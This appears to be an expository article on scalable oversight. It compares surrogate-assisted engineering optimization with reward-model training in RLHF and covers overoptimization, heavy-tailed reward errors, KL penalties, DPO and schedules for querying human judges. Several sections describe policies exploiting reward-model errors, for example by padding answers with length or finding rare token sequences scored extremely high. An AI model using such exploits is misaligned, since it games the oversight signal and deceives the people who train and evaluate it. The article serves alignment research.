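# When to query the costly human judge in scalable oversight

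## Why a learned model stands in for the human judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems when people cannot check everything the systems produce. A language model in training may generate hundreds of thousands of responses, and a careful reader needs minutes for each. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a small share of the responses, fit a second model to those judgements, and train the language model against the second model's scores, which are much cheaper to obtain than human judgements. Those scores are only approximately right, so developers eventually have to collect more human judgements, which costs money and takes time.

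Suppose a developer samples four responses to each of 50,000 prompts, which gives 200,000 responses to score. If a person needs two minutes to judge each one carefully, scoring them all would take about 6,700 hours, more than three years of one person's full-time work. If people score only 5,000 responses, the work takes about 167 hours and covers 2.5% of the total. The learned model scores the other 97.5%, and it must produce new scores whenever training changes the responses.

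Engineers faced the same choice long before language models existed, with a slow simulation in the place of the human reader.

### The loop in engineering

Aircraft designers test a shape with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically simulates the air flowing around it. Jin (2005) reports in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a single three-dimensional run takes over ten hours on a high-performance computer. Here, the simulated performance is the *true objective*, the quantity one wants to optimize but can measure only with a lot of time or other resources.

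Many methods that search for good designs need thousands of measurements. An *evolutionary algorithm* starts from a random population of candidate designs, makes offspring by recombining and randomly altering them, scores the offspring with a *fitness function*, and keeps the better candidates as parents for the next round, or *generation*. At ten hours per score, a single computer would need six weeks per generation for a population of 100.

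*Surrogate-assisted optimization* gets around this with a *surrogate*, a cheap learned model that predicts the true objective. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Evaluate a few candidates on the true objective.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Search for better candidates using the surrogate's predictions.
4. Evaluate some of the finds on the true objective, add the results to the data, and return to step 2.

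*Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an airfoil problem in which a surrogate model helped choose which designs to simulate. Fourteen control points defined the shape, and the aim was a low ratio of drag to lift. The search began with 70 simulated designs and could simulate 84 more. Each search on the surrogate moved a population of 100 candidates through up to 100 iterations, so choosing one design to simulate could take as many as 10,000 predictions. The best shape improved the ratio by 35% over the baseline, but this was the best result from twenty runs, so a typical run of 154 simulations may have gained less. At ten hours each, 154 simulations would take about nine weeks of computing, while 10,000 would take more than eleven years.

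Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Engineers use the term *evolution control* for the rule that decides which candidates, or which whole generations, are evaluated with the true objective. An *infill criterion* is a formula that ranks candidates by how useful a true evaluation of each would be. Both are needed because the surrogate isn't accurate everywhere. Jin warns that a search relying on the surrogate alone will very likely settle on a false optimum, a design that is best according to the surrogate but not the true objective.

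A good infill criterion usually needs to know how sure the surrogate is, which explains the popularity of the *Gaussian process*, known to engineers as kriging. This model treats the scores of two designs as correlated, and the correlation falls as the designs move apart. In the form that Jin gives as a common choice, the correlation between designs x and x′ is

exp(−Σ θᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|²),

where the sum runs over the design's coordinates and the data determine how fast the correlation decays along each one. For a new design the model returns a mean, which is its prediction, and a standard deviation, which is small near designs already simulated and grows away from them. Imagine two airfoils with a predicted drag-to-lift ratio of 0.80 relative to the baseline, one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other of 0.10. Simulating the first would tell the engineer almost nothing new. The second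 could turn out to be 0.70, or 0.90, and either answer would improve the surrogate.

### The loop with a person in it

The term scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, which illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's true objective is how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. But a robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

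Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Here the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. A crude baseline learns only from the labelled episodes, and so learns slowly. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. In a more interesting variant, the agent can request the reward on the episodes where it would help most.

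Later writers broadened the term "scalable oversight". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still describes it as training an agent with sparse human feedback, while *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, extends it to keeping systems aligned even when they surpass human expertise. The older sense, in which the judge is competent but expensive, fits the question of when to query the judge more naturally.

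*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) put the idea into practice. It trains a *policy*, which for a language model is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns from the comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. One cycle of collecting labels, updating the reward model and optimizing the policy is a *labelling round*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the learned reward a "surrogate objective", using the same word as the engineers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this makes the learning semi-supervised without further effort, since labelled episodes train the reward model and unlabelled ones still improve the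 policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents could be trained with little human time. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks, which may need thousands of hours of experience. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, spending three to five seconds on the average pair. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with real people used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious formula. The method has since been applied to language models, but these time figures don't carry over because judging a long written answer takes far longer than judging a two-second clip.

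To turn comparisons into scores, both Christiano and colleagues and most later work use the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

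The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the standard measure of how far optimization has moved a policy from where it started. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over prompts x and over responses y drawn from the trained policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimize, draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

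*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) represents human preferences as a reward r that nobody observes. A developer fits an estimate r̂ to M comparisons, then looks for the policy with the highest expected r̂ among those within K nats of the starting policy. M is the amount of human judgement the developer buys, and K limits how strongly the developer can optimize r̂.

If nobody observes r, it is hard to tell whether a policy has really improved. Asking people again at every stage of training would show this, but developers were trying to avoid that expense. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people in their experiments with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller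 reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finding the true score of any response then takes one more run of a model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger because real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a small model learning from a large one has a similar shortfall. However, Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels had none of the inconsistency of human ones.

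That inconsistency, whether it comes from real disagreement or noise in the judgements, creates *aleatoric uncertainty*, which a better-fitted reward model cannot remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more labels reduce it. The same prediction can reflect either kind. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 50% chance of beating response B. More labels are worth collecting if the model was trained on nothing like this pair and everyone would choose A, but not if people really do split evenly, because the prediction is then already right.

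Christiano and colleagues handled missing data and human error separately. They trained several reward models on different random resamples of the labels and treated disagreement among the models as an approximate sign of missing data. For human error, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability that the person prefers one option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward.

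### When people were the fitness function

Evolutionary computation used human judges well before RLHF. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on methods that replace the fitness function with a human user, for tasks such as composing melodies, fitting hearing aids and reconstructing faces. In one picture-making system, the program displays 20 images, the user selects the ones they like, and the program breeds 20 more from those.

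Users tired quickly, so Takagi put the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations, a tiny search by the field's standards. Jin therefore lists human evaluation, along with slow simulation, as a reason to build a surrogate. Early surrogates predicted a candidate's rating from its distance to candidates the user had already rated. One scored 200 candidates this way and showed the user only the best 10.

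Llorà, Sastry and colleagues came even closer to a modern reward model in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (2005). According to the University of Illinois, the user's choices between solutions give a partial ranking, which the algorithm extends to a complete one. A surrogate learns from the ranks, and the algorithm optimizes this "synthetic fitness" as an educated guess at what the user prefers. Apart from the evolutionary search, this is a fair description of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2006 onwards that optimized on human preferences outside reinforcement learning.

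It is less clear how much labour these surrogates saved. In a test on the design of a micromachine part, *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* reports that four hand-written fuzzy rules predicted the user's score 77% of the time, equivalent to a 51% cut in human effort. Four machine-learning classifiers did well on validation data but fell short with actual users, whose scoring varied too much. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues cut the number of user evaluations tenfold by having the user pick a favourite from a small subset only once every several generations, but they measured this on Onemax, a standard test problem with a known fitness function. Takagi describes a display that ordered candidates by predicted rating. The predictions held up in simulation, but tests with people found no significant drop in fatigue.

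### Matching the terms

| Surrogate-assisted optimization | Reward-model training |
|---|---|
| Candidate design | Policy |
| True objective: a slow simulation or experiment | True objective: a considered human judgement, or a gold reward model in experiments |
| Surrogate, such as a Gaussian process | Reward model |
| Evolutionary algorithm or other search | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling |
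| Evolution control | Rule for when people label, and which outputs |
| Infill criterion | Rule for choosing which pairs people compare |
| One cycle of simulating, refitting and searching | Labelling round |
| Convergence to a false optimum | Overoptimization |

Optimizing an airfoil is similar enough to optimizing a policy that the engineering literature is worth searching for methods, but the two differ in three ways. First, one simulation is enough to measure an airfoil, which is a single design defined by fourteen control points, whereas a policy is a distribution over responses. Each human judgement covers only one or two responses sampled from that distribution, so estimating the policy's overall quality takes many judgements.

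A simulation also returns a number on a fixed scale, which an engineer can compare with the best number so far, while a human comparison shows only which of two responses someone preferred. Liu and colleagues note that such data can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. Engineering has surrogates that predict ranks and can work with this kind of data, but any infill criterion that relies on a measured best value needs reworking first.

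Finally, the human judge can err. The objective that engineers treat as true is also imperfect, since a CFD run only approximates a wind tunnel. But people get tired, disagree with each other, and may answer the same question differently on another day, and a policy in training can drift towards whatever its judge tends to misjudge.

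## How an optimizer exploits errors in the learned model

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still lead a search to a bad design. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate designs whose true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The surrogate is exactly right about 9,990 of them but gives the other ten, which are no better than the rest, a score of 1.5. Its average error is about 0.001, which would look excellent in a test on random designs. Yet a search for the highest score always returns one of the ten, with an expected true quality of 0.5, the same as a design picked at random.

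Each of the ten is a false optimum of the kind Jin warns about. Jin thinks such optima are hard to avoid because designs have many dimensions and the samples are few and badly spread, so no surrogate is right everywhere. The search makes this worse by moving towards designs that the surrogate overrates and away from those it underrates.

*Surrogate exploitation* is optimization that raises a surrogate's score through errors in the surrogate rather than by improving the true objective. When the surrogate is a reward model, this is usually called *overoptimization*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

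### The cost of picking the highest score

An optimizer can exploit ordinary noise, not just errors as blatant as those ten designs. Suppose a response's true value V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is V + X, where X is an independent error with the same distribution. A developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

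The variances of V and X add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. V and X contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, half of what the reward model predicts. A judge that made no errors would have found a response worth 3.24 on average.

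Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal distributions. If V and X both have mean 0, the expected true value of a response with score s is

E[V | V + X = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the true value's share of the score falls from a half to a fifth. The winner of 1,000 then scores 7.25, but its true value is only 1.45. The worse reward model gives the higher score, so a high score after optimization is no evidence that the reward model is good.

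With errors of this kind, the winning candidate's true value is on average lower than its score, but searching over more candidates never reduces that expected true value. It is a fixed share of the winning score, which keeps rising with the number of candidates.

### Errors that bring the true value down

Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly right, and the remaining one triggers a bug that adds a bonus. The bonuses vary enormously in size, and all are far larger than the differences in true value. With ten candidates, there is a 99% chance that none triggers the bug, so the best response almost always wins. With 10,000 candidates, the winner is almost certainly the response with the largest bonus, which on average is worth no more than a response picked at random.

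| Candidates | Winning score, normal error | True value, normal error | True value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The bug is a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in the last two columns. It models optimization as keeping only responses that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the kept responses returns to the average of all responses. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

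*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the Alignment Forum post from which the paper grew, explains why tails matter so much. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. A very high score is therefore extremely unlikely to come from error alone, and most high scores combine a fairly large error with a fairly large true value. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from a single extreme error.

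A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, doesn't reliably protect against heavy-tailed reward errors. Suppose one response in 10 million gets a mistaken score of a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times raises its average score by about 10, yet its divergence from the starting policy is only 0.00004 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for best-of-4 sampling. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, policies can achieve any average reward, however high, with arbitrarily small divergence.

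Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that it would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy, but its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two models, both from 2024 or earlier. The theorem showing that light tails are safe also assumes that the error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

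Failures of independence are probably the bigger worry. If the errors are independent, optimization can at worst return the true value to where it started, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. It can make the policy worse than before only if the errors depend on the response's features. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, and optimization pushes the policy towards lengths at which the pattern no longer holds. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The reward model's error here grows with distance from its training data, and optimization moves the policy away from that data.

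Dependence can also do harm in less obvious ways. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers a reward model that is perfectly accurate for responses more than one standard deviation from average, but whose error has a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Almost all very high scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the true value of the selected responses stops growing. The comment puts the limit at 0, but it is actually 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With the larger error everywhere, the model would be less accurate, but the true value would keep rising at a fifth of the score.

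### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the true score falls. They trained their smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs that the gold model had labelled and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad range of instructions. They optimized it against each reward model, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

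They measured distance as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, and put the starting policy's average gold score at 0. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimization and β the losses that build up with distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, trying several forms and keeping those that fitted best. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

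To see what the best-of-n curve implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones. Then R = d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and the gain is 1.25. The gain is back to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. Because the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, these distances can be turned into numbers of samples:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
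|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

On this curve, going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds very little, and losing the whole gain would take an impractical number of samples. The same doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, which isn't limited to picking from the starting policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

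Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the reward model's initial gain and α to the selection effect, and most of β to failures outside the training data. The normal-error model can't explain a falling gold score, so the fall must have another cause. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which suggests that they fail less outside their training data. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly changed with reward model size.

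Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for pure guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 brought it down to 0.655. The 2,000 figure may not hold in other settings, since Gao and colleagues mention that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted part of this result. They found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later supplied one, in which the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

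Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher reward-model score at a given KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at that divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as early stopping would. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can set where optimization stops, but the developer still has to find out where it should stop.

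For a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the policy samples more answers. In one example, the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model's top choice among 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, which had a much higher reward-model score but a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, and few people would agree. The experiment measures how the small model's errors lower the score from the larger gold model, but not how the gold model, or a human labeller, is wrong about what people want.

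### Optimizing without further queries

Some engineers can't make new queries to the true objective. A laboratory may have the results of an old screening campaign but no money for another. In *offline model-based optimization*, an engineer fits a surrogate to a fixed dataset and uses the surrogate to search for a good solution, without being able to collect new data to correct it. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes this as active learning with zero rounds.

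In the simplest method a neural network f̂ learns to predict a design's score, and the search repeatedly moves the design x in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

x ← x + η∇f̂(x),

where η is the step size. Nothing in this rule keeps x near the data. Kim and colleagues call the resulting failure "objective hacking" and use the term interchangeably with reward hacking.

Designs with uncertain surrogate predictions are worth simulating when more simulations can be run. Without further simulations, these designs offer only risk, so offline methods avoid them. Some methods train the surrogate to give low scores to designs far from the data. Others average several surrogates, which helps less when the surrogates share errors, or steer the search away from regions of high uncertainty. The KL penalty in RLHF serves the same purpose by keeping the policy's responses similar to those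 the reward model was trained on.

Conservative methods can work. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven recent methods on Design-Bench, a standard set of test problems. In one task, designing the body of a simulated four-legged robot, the best design in the dataset scored 0.57 and most of the methods found one above 0.9. But the scoring makes the methods look better than they are, because each submits 128 designs and receives the score of the best one. Outside a benchmark, it would take 128 true evaluations to identify that design.

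Lyu and colleagues argue that surrogates should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their values, since finding the best design only requires knowing which designs are better. Reward models already have this advantage because they learn from comparisons. But ranking doesn't remove the dominant source of error in the paper's analysis, which is the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs and grows with the distance between them. When Lyu and colleagues trained surrogates for a function of two variables on only the worst 60% of designs, ranking errors became more frequent further from the data for every method they tried. They conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the best designs lie far enough away. Their theorem is an upper bound on the error, though, so by itself it shows where low error is no longer guaranteed, not that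 every method must fail there.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of outright impossibility that concern *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theoretical notion of learning a function well. Roughly, a class of functions is PAC learnable if a reasonable number of random samples is enough, with high probability, to predict a function's values accurately on average. One of the results concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions are PAC learnable, and anyone who can query them freely can minimize them efficiently. Yet no algorithm that sees only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. The reason is similar to that for the ten bad designs at the start of this section, in that the samples reveal almost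 everything about the function except the part that determines where its minimum lies.

Qian and colleagues find that, in the cases they study, the surrogate only has to be accurate at the points the optimizer visits. Suppose the task is to place ten cameras to cover as much of a building as possible, and the optimizer adds one camera at a time, always choosing the spot that adds the most coverage. With exact coverage figures, this procedure guarantees at least 65% of the best possible coverage. By their formula, the guarantee drops to 59% if the surrogate is off by up to 1% along the way, and to 30% if it is off by up to 10%, because small errors accumulate over the ten choices. Errors about placements that the procedure never considers don't affect the guarantee.

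Checking a surrogate along the path an optimizer takes requires far fewer evaluations of the true objective than checking it everywhere. But the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows in advance where it will lead, and labels collected before the search can easily miss it.

### Direct preference methods and larger reward models

If the trouble comes from the reward model's errors, one might hope to escape it by doing without a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons directly. It treats

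c × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as the reward of response y to prompt x, where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and c a constant that controls how tightly training holds the two together. Raising a response's probability then amounts to raising its reward, and the policy learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, just as a reward model would.

DPO still overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They had GPT-4 judge how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting points, this win rate rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted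 to reinforcement learning also fit this curve well. Most of the runs they tracked during training reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the deterioration to an under-constrained training problem. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in each pair in the dataset, so training can widen that gap while shifting probability to responses that nobody has judged. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated much less, and hardly at all when trained with IPO. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem, so long answers can't fully explain it.

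Larger reward models help, as Gao and colleagues found, and recent experiments confirm this at larger sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write down which is better. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Each judge then compared new pairs of stories from a policy in training, and the policy learned from those verdicts by DPO. Larger judges generally produced better policies, as rated by the gold model, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Across the runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of well over 100 Elo points.

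However, size didn't stop policies from getting worse late in training. Policies trained with judges that gave an immediate verdict lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run. With judges that reasoned first, the average loss was 130 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 68% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues varied the constant c with one of the immediate-verdict judges, the loosest setting gave the highest gold rating, so the tighter, more cautious settings had prevented some improvement.

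In their experiments, a more accurate judge did not reliably train a better policy. The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they produced the policy with the lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among successive versions of a single judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues had found something similar with DPO, where the accuracy of the implicit reward barely predicted the win rate among models of the same size. A fixed test set measures the reward model's accuracy only on outputs like those in the set, and training moves the policy toward different ones.

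The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable than the other findings, because the gold model also gives immediate verdicts and may share the preferences of judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had another large model compare the policies at their peaks, it preferred those trained by the immediate-verdict judges in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. A policy with a high gold rating can also behave strangely. At the peak of one immediate-verdict run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line, a flaw that no judge can detect by comparing two stories at a time.

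## How often to consult the true objective

Labels collected before a search begins may not cover the designs it will reach, so engineers keep consulting the true objective during the search when they can. Evolution control determines how often they do so and for which candidates. We can compare the main procedures using a hypothetical evolutionary algorithm that has a population of 40 designs, makes 40 offspring in each generation, and needs a slow simulation to find each design's true score.

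### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest option is *no evolution control*, in which the engineer fits the surrogate once and runs the whole search on its predictions, as in offline optimization. Simulating the winner can reveal that the search went wrong, but only after the search has ended. Jin found this approach common, usually because researchers assumed the surrogate was accurate.

*Individual-based control* consults the true objective in every generation:

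1. The surrogate predicts the scores of all 40 offspring.
2. The engineer simulates some of them, say 20, and refits the surrogate to the results.
3. The algorithm picks the next population from parents and offspring, using true scores where it has them and predictions elsewhere.

The engineer can choose the 20 at random (the *random strategy*) or take those with the best predictions (the *best strategy*). *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), a patent application, compares the two on a standard 12-variable test function, with a neural network as the surrogate and 12 offspring per generation. The random strategy found the optimum only when at least nine of the 12 received true evaluations. The best strategy worked much better. Retraining the network on the new scores helped further, and evaluating about half of the offspring was then enough to get close to the optimum.

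Evaluating half the candidates saves time but doesn't necessarily improve the result. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, used the best strategy to tune the parameters of two economic simulations. They tried five kinds of surrogate with two search algorithms and four measures of fit. The surrogates cut computing time significantly in most comparisons, but none significantly improved average accuracy, and the two simplest surrogates made it worse in one setting. One combination cut the error by 63.8% on one simulation, but it was the best of the many they tried.

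*Generation-based control* leaves longer gaps between true evaluations:

1. The engineer fits the surrogate to all the true scores so far.
2. The search runs for a set number of generations, say 30, on predictions alone.
3. The engineer simulates the best-predicted design, or the whole current population, and returns to step 1.

*Pre-selection* uses the surrogate only as a filter:

1. The surrogate predicts whether each offspring is better than its parent.
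2. The engineer simulates only the offspring that it predicts to be better.
3. An offspring replaces its parent only if its true score is better.

With pre-selection, a mistaken prediction can waste a simulation or throw away a good design, but it can't bring a bad design into the population. In individual-based and generation-based control, an overrated design can survive because of its predicted score and become a parent.

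This protection seems to matter with real surrogates. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared pre-selection with three forms of individual-based control on three test functions, allowing 1,200 true evaluations per run. Its version of pre-selection made 24 offspring, evaluated the 12 with the best predictions on the true objective, and chose parents only from those 12. Pre-selection was the most stable of the four methods. On one function with many local optima, it beat the same algorithm without a surrogate in almost all of 20 runs, while the results of the other controls varied widely. One of those controls, called the "best strategy", did not improve significantly on the plain algorithm even on the simplest function.

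### Why a fixed frequency can fail

Jin warns that consulting the true objective at a fixed frequency can make the search oscillate when the surrogate has large errors. As a toy example, suppose a design has one setting, x, and its true score is −x², so the best setting is 0. The surrogate is a straight line with the correct slope at the last simulated design, and each generation moves x by 0.5 in the direction the line predicts is better.

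The search starts at x = −1, where the line slopes upwards to the right. If the engineer runs a simulation every ten generations, the search travels five units, to x = 4. The line predicts a score of 9 there, but the true score is −16. The refitted line slopes the other way, so ten generations later the search is back at −1 and the cycle repeats. With a simulation every two generations, the search would reach 0 and stay there.

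*Adaptive control* shortens the interval when the surrogate's predictions turn out badly and lengthens it when they turn out well. Jin and Sendhoff divide the search into cycles of equal length and vary η, the number of generations per cycle that use the true objective:

η(next) = η(min) + ⌊(E / E(max)) × (η(max) − η(min))⌋.

E is the surrogate's error on the designs simulated during the last cycle, E(max) is the largest error the engineer allows, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a cycle has ten generations and η can range from 1 to 9. If the error is half of E(max), five generations of the next cycle use the true objective, and if it is a tenth, one does. Keeping η(min) at 1 or more ensures there are always new true scores for measuring the error.

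Jin and Sendhoff tried the method on one problem, a turbine blade, and the gain was modest. With 874 flow simulations, the search ran for 185 generations with a surrogate and about 73 without one. The final blade had a pressure loss of 0.110 with the surrogate and 0.113 without it, and the air left both blades at almost the same angle. Because the surrogate-assisted search had settled by about generation 120, they estimated that it saved over 30% of the computing time.

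The rule in Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, is closer to what a reward model would need, because it uses only rankings. After each generation that receives true evaluations, the algorithm calculates Err, the share of pairs that the previous surrogate put in the wrong order, and averages it with earlier values. A perfect surrogate has an Err of 0, and guessing gives 0.5. The next surrogate then runs for

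n = ⌊20 × (0.45 − Err) / 0.45⌋

generations before the next check. With 10% of pairs in the wrong order, n is 15; with 30%, it is 6. At 45% or more, the algorithm stops using the surrogate.

The resulting algorithm was two to three times as fast as the same search without a surrogate on functions with a single optimum, and gained less on functions with many. Loshchilov and colleagues also tested fixed intervals. On several functions, intervals of 5 to 15 generations made the search two to four times as fast, but on one the surrogate misled the search and the best interval was zero. An engineer with a new problem wouldn't know in advance whether the surrogate would help or mislead the search.

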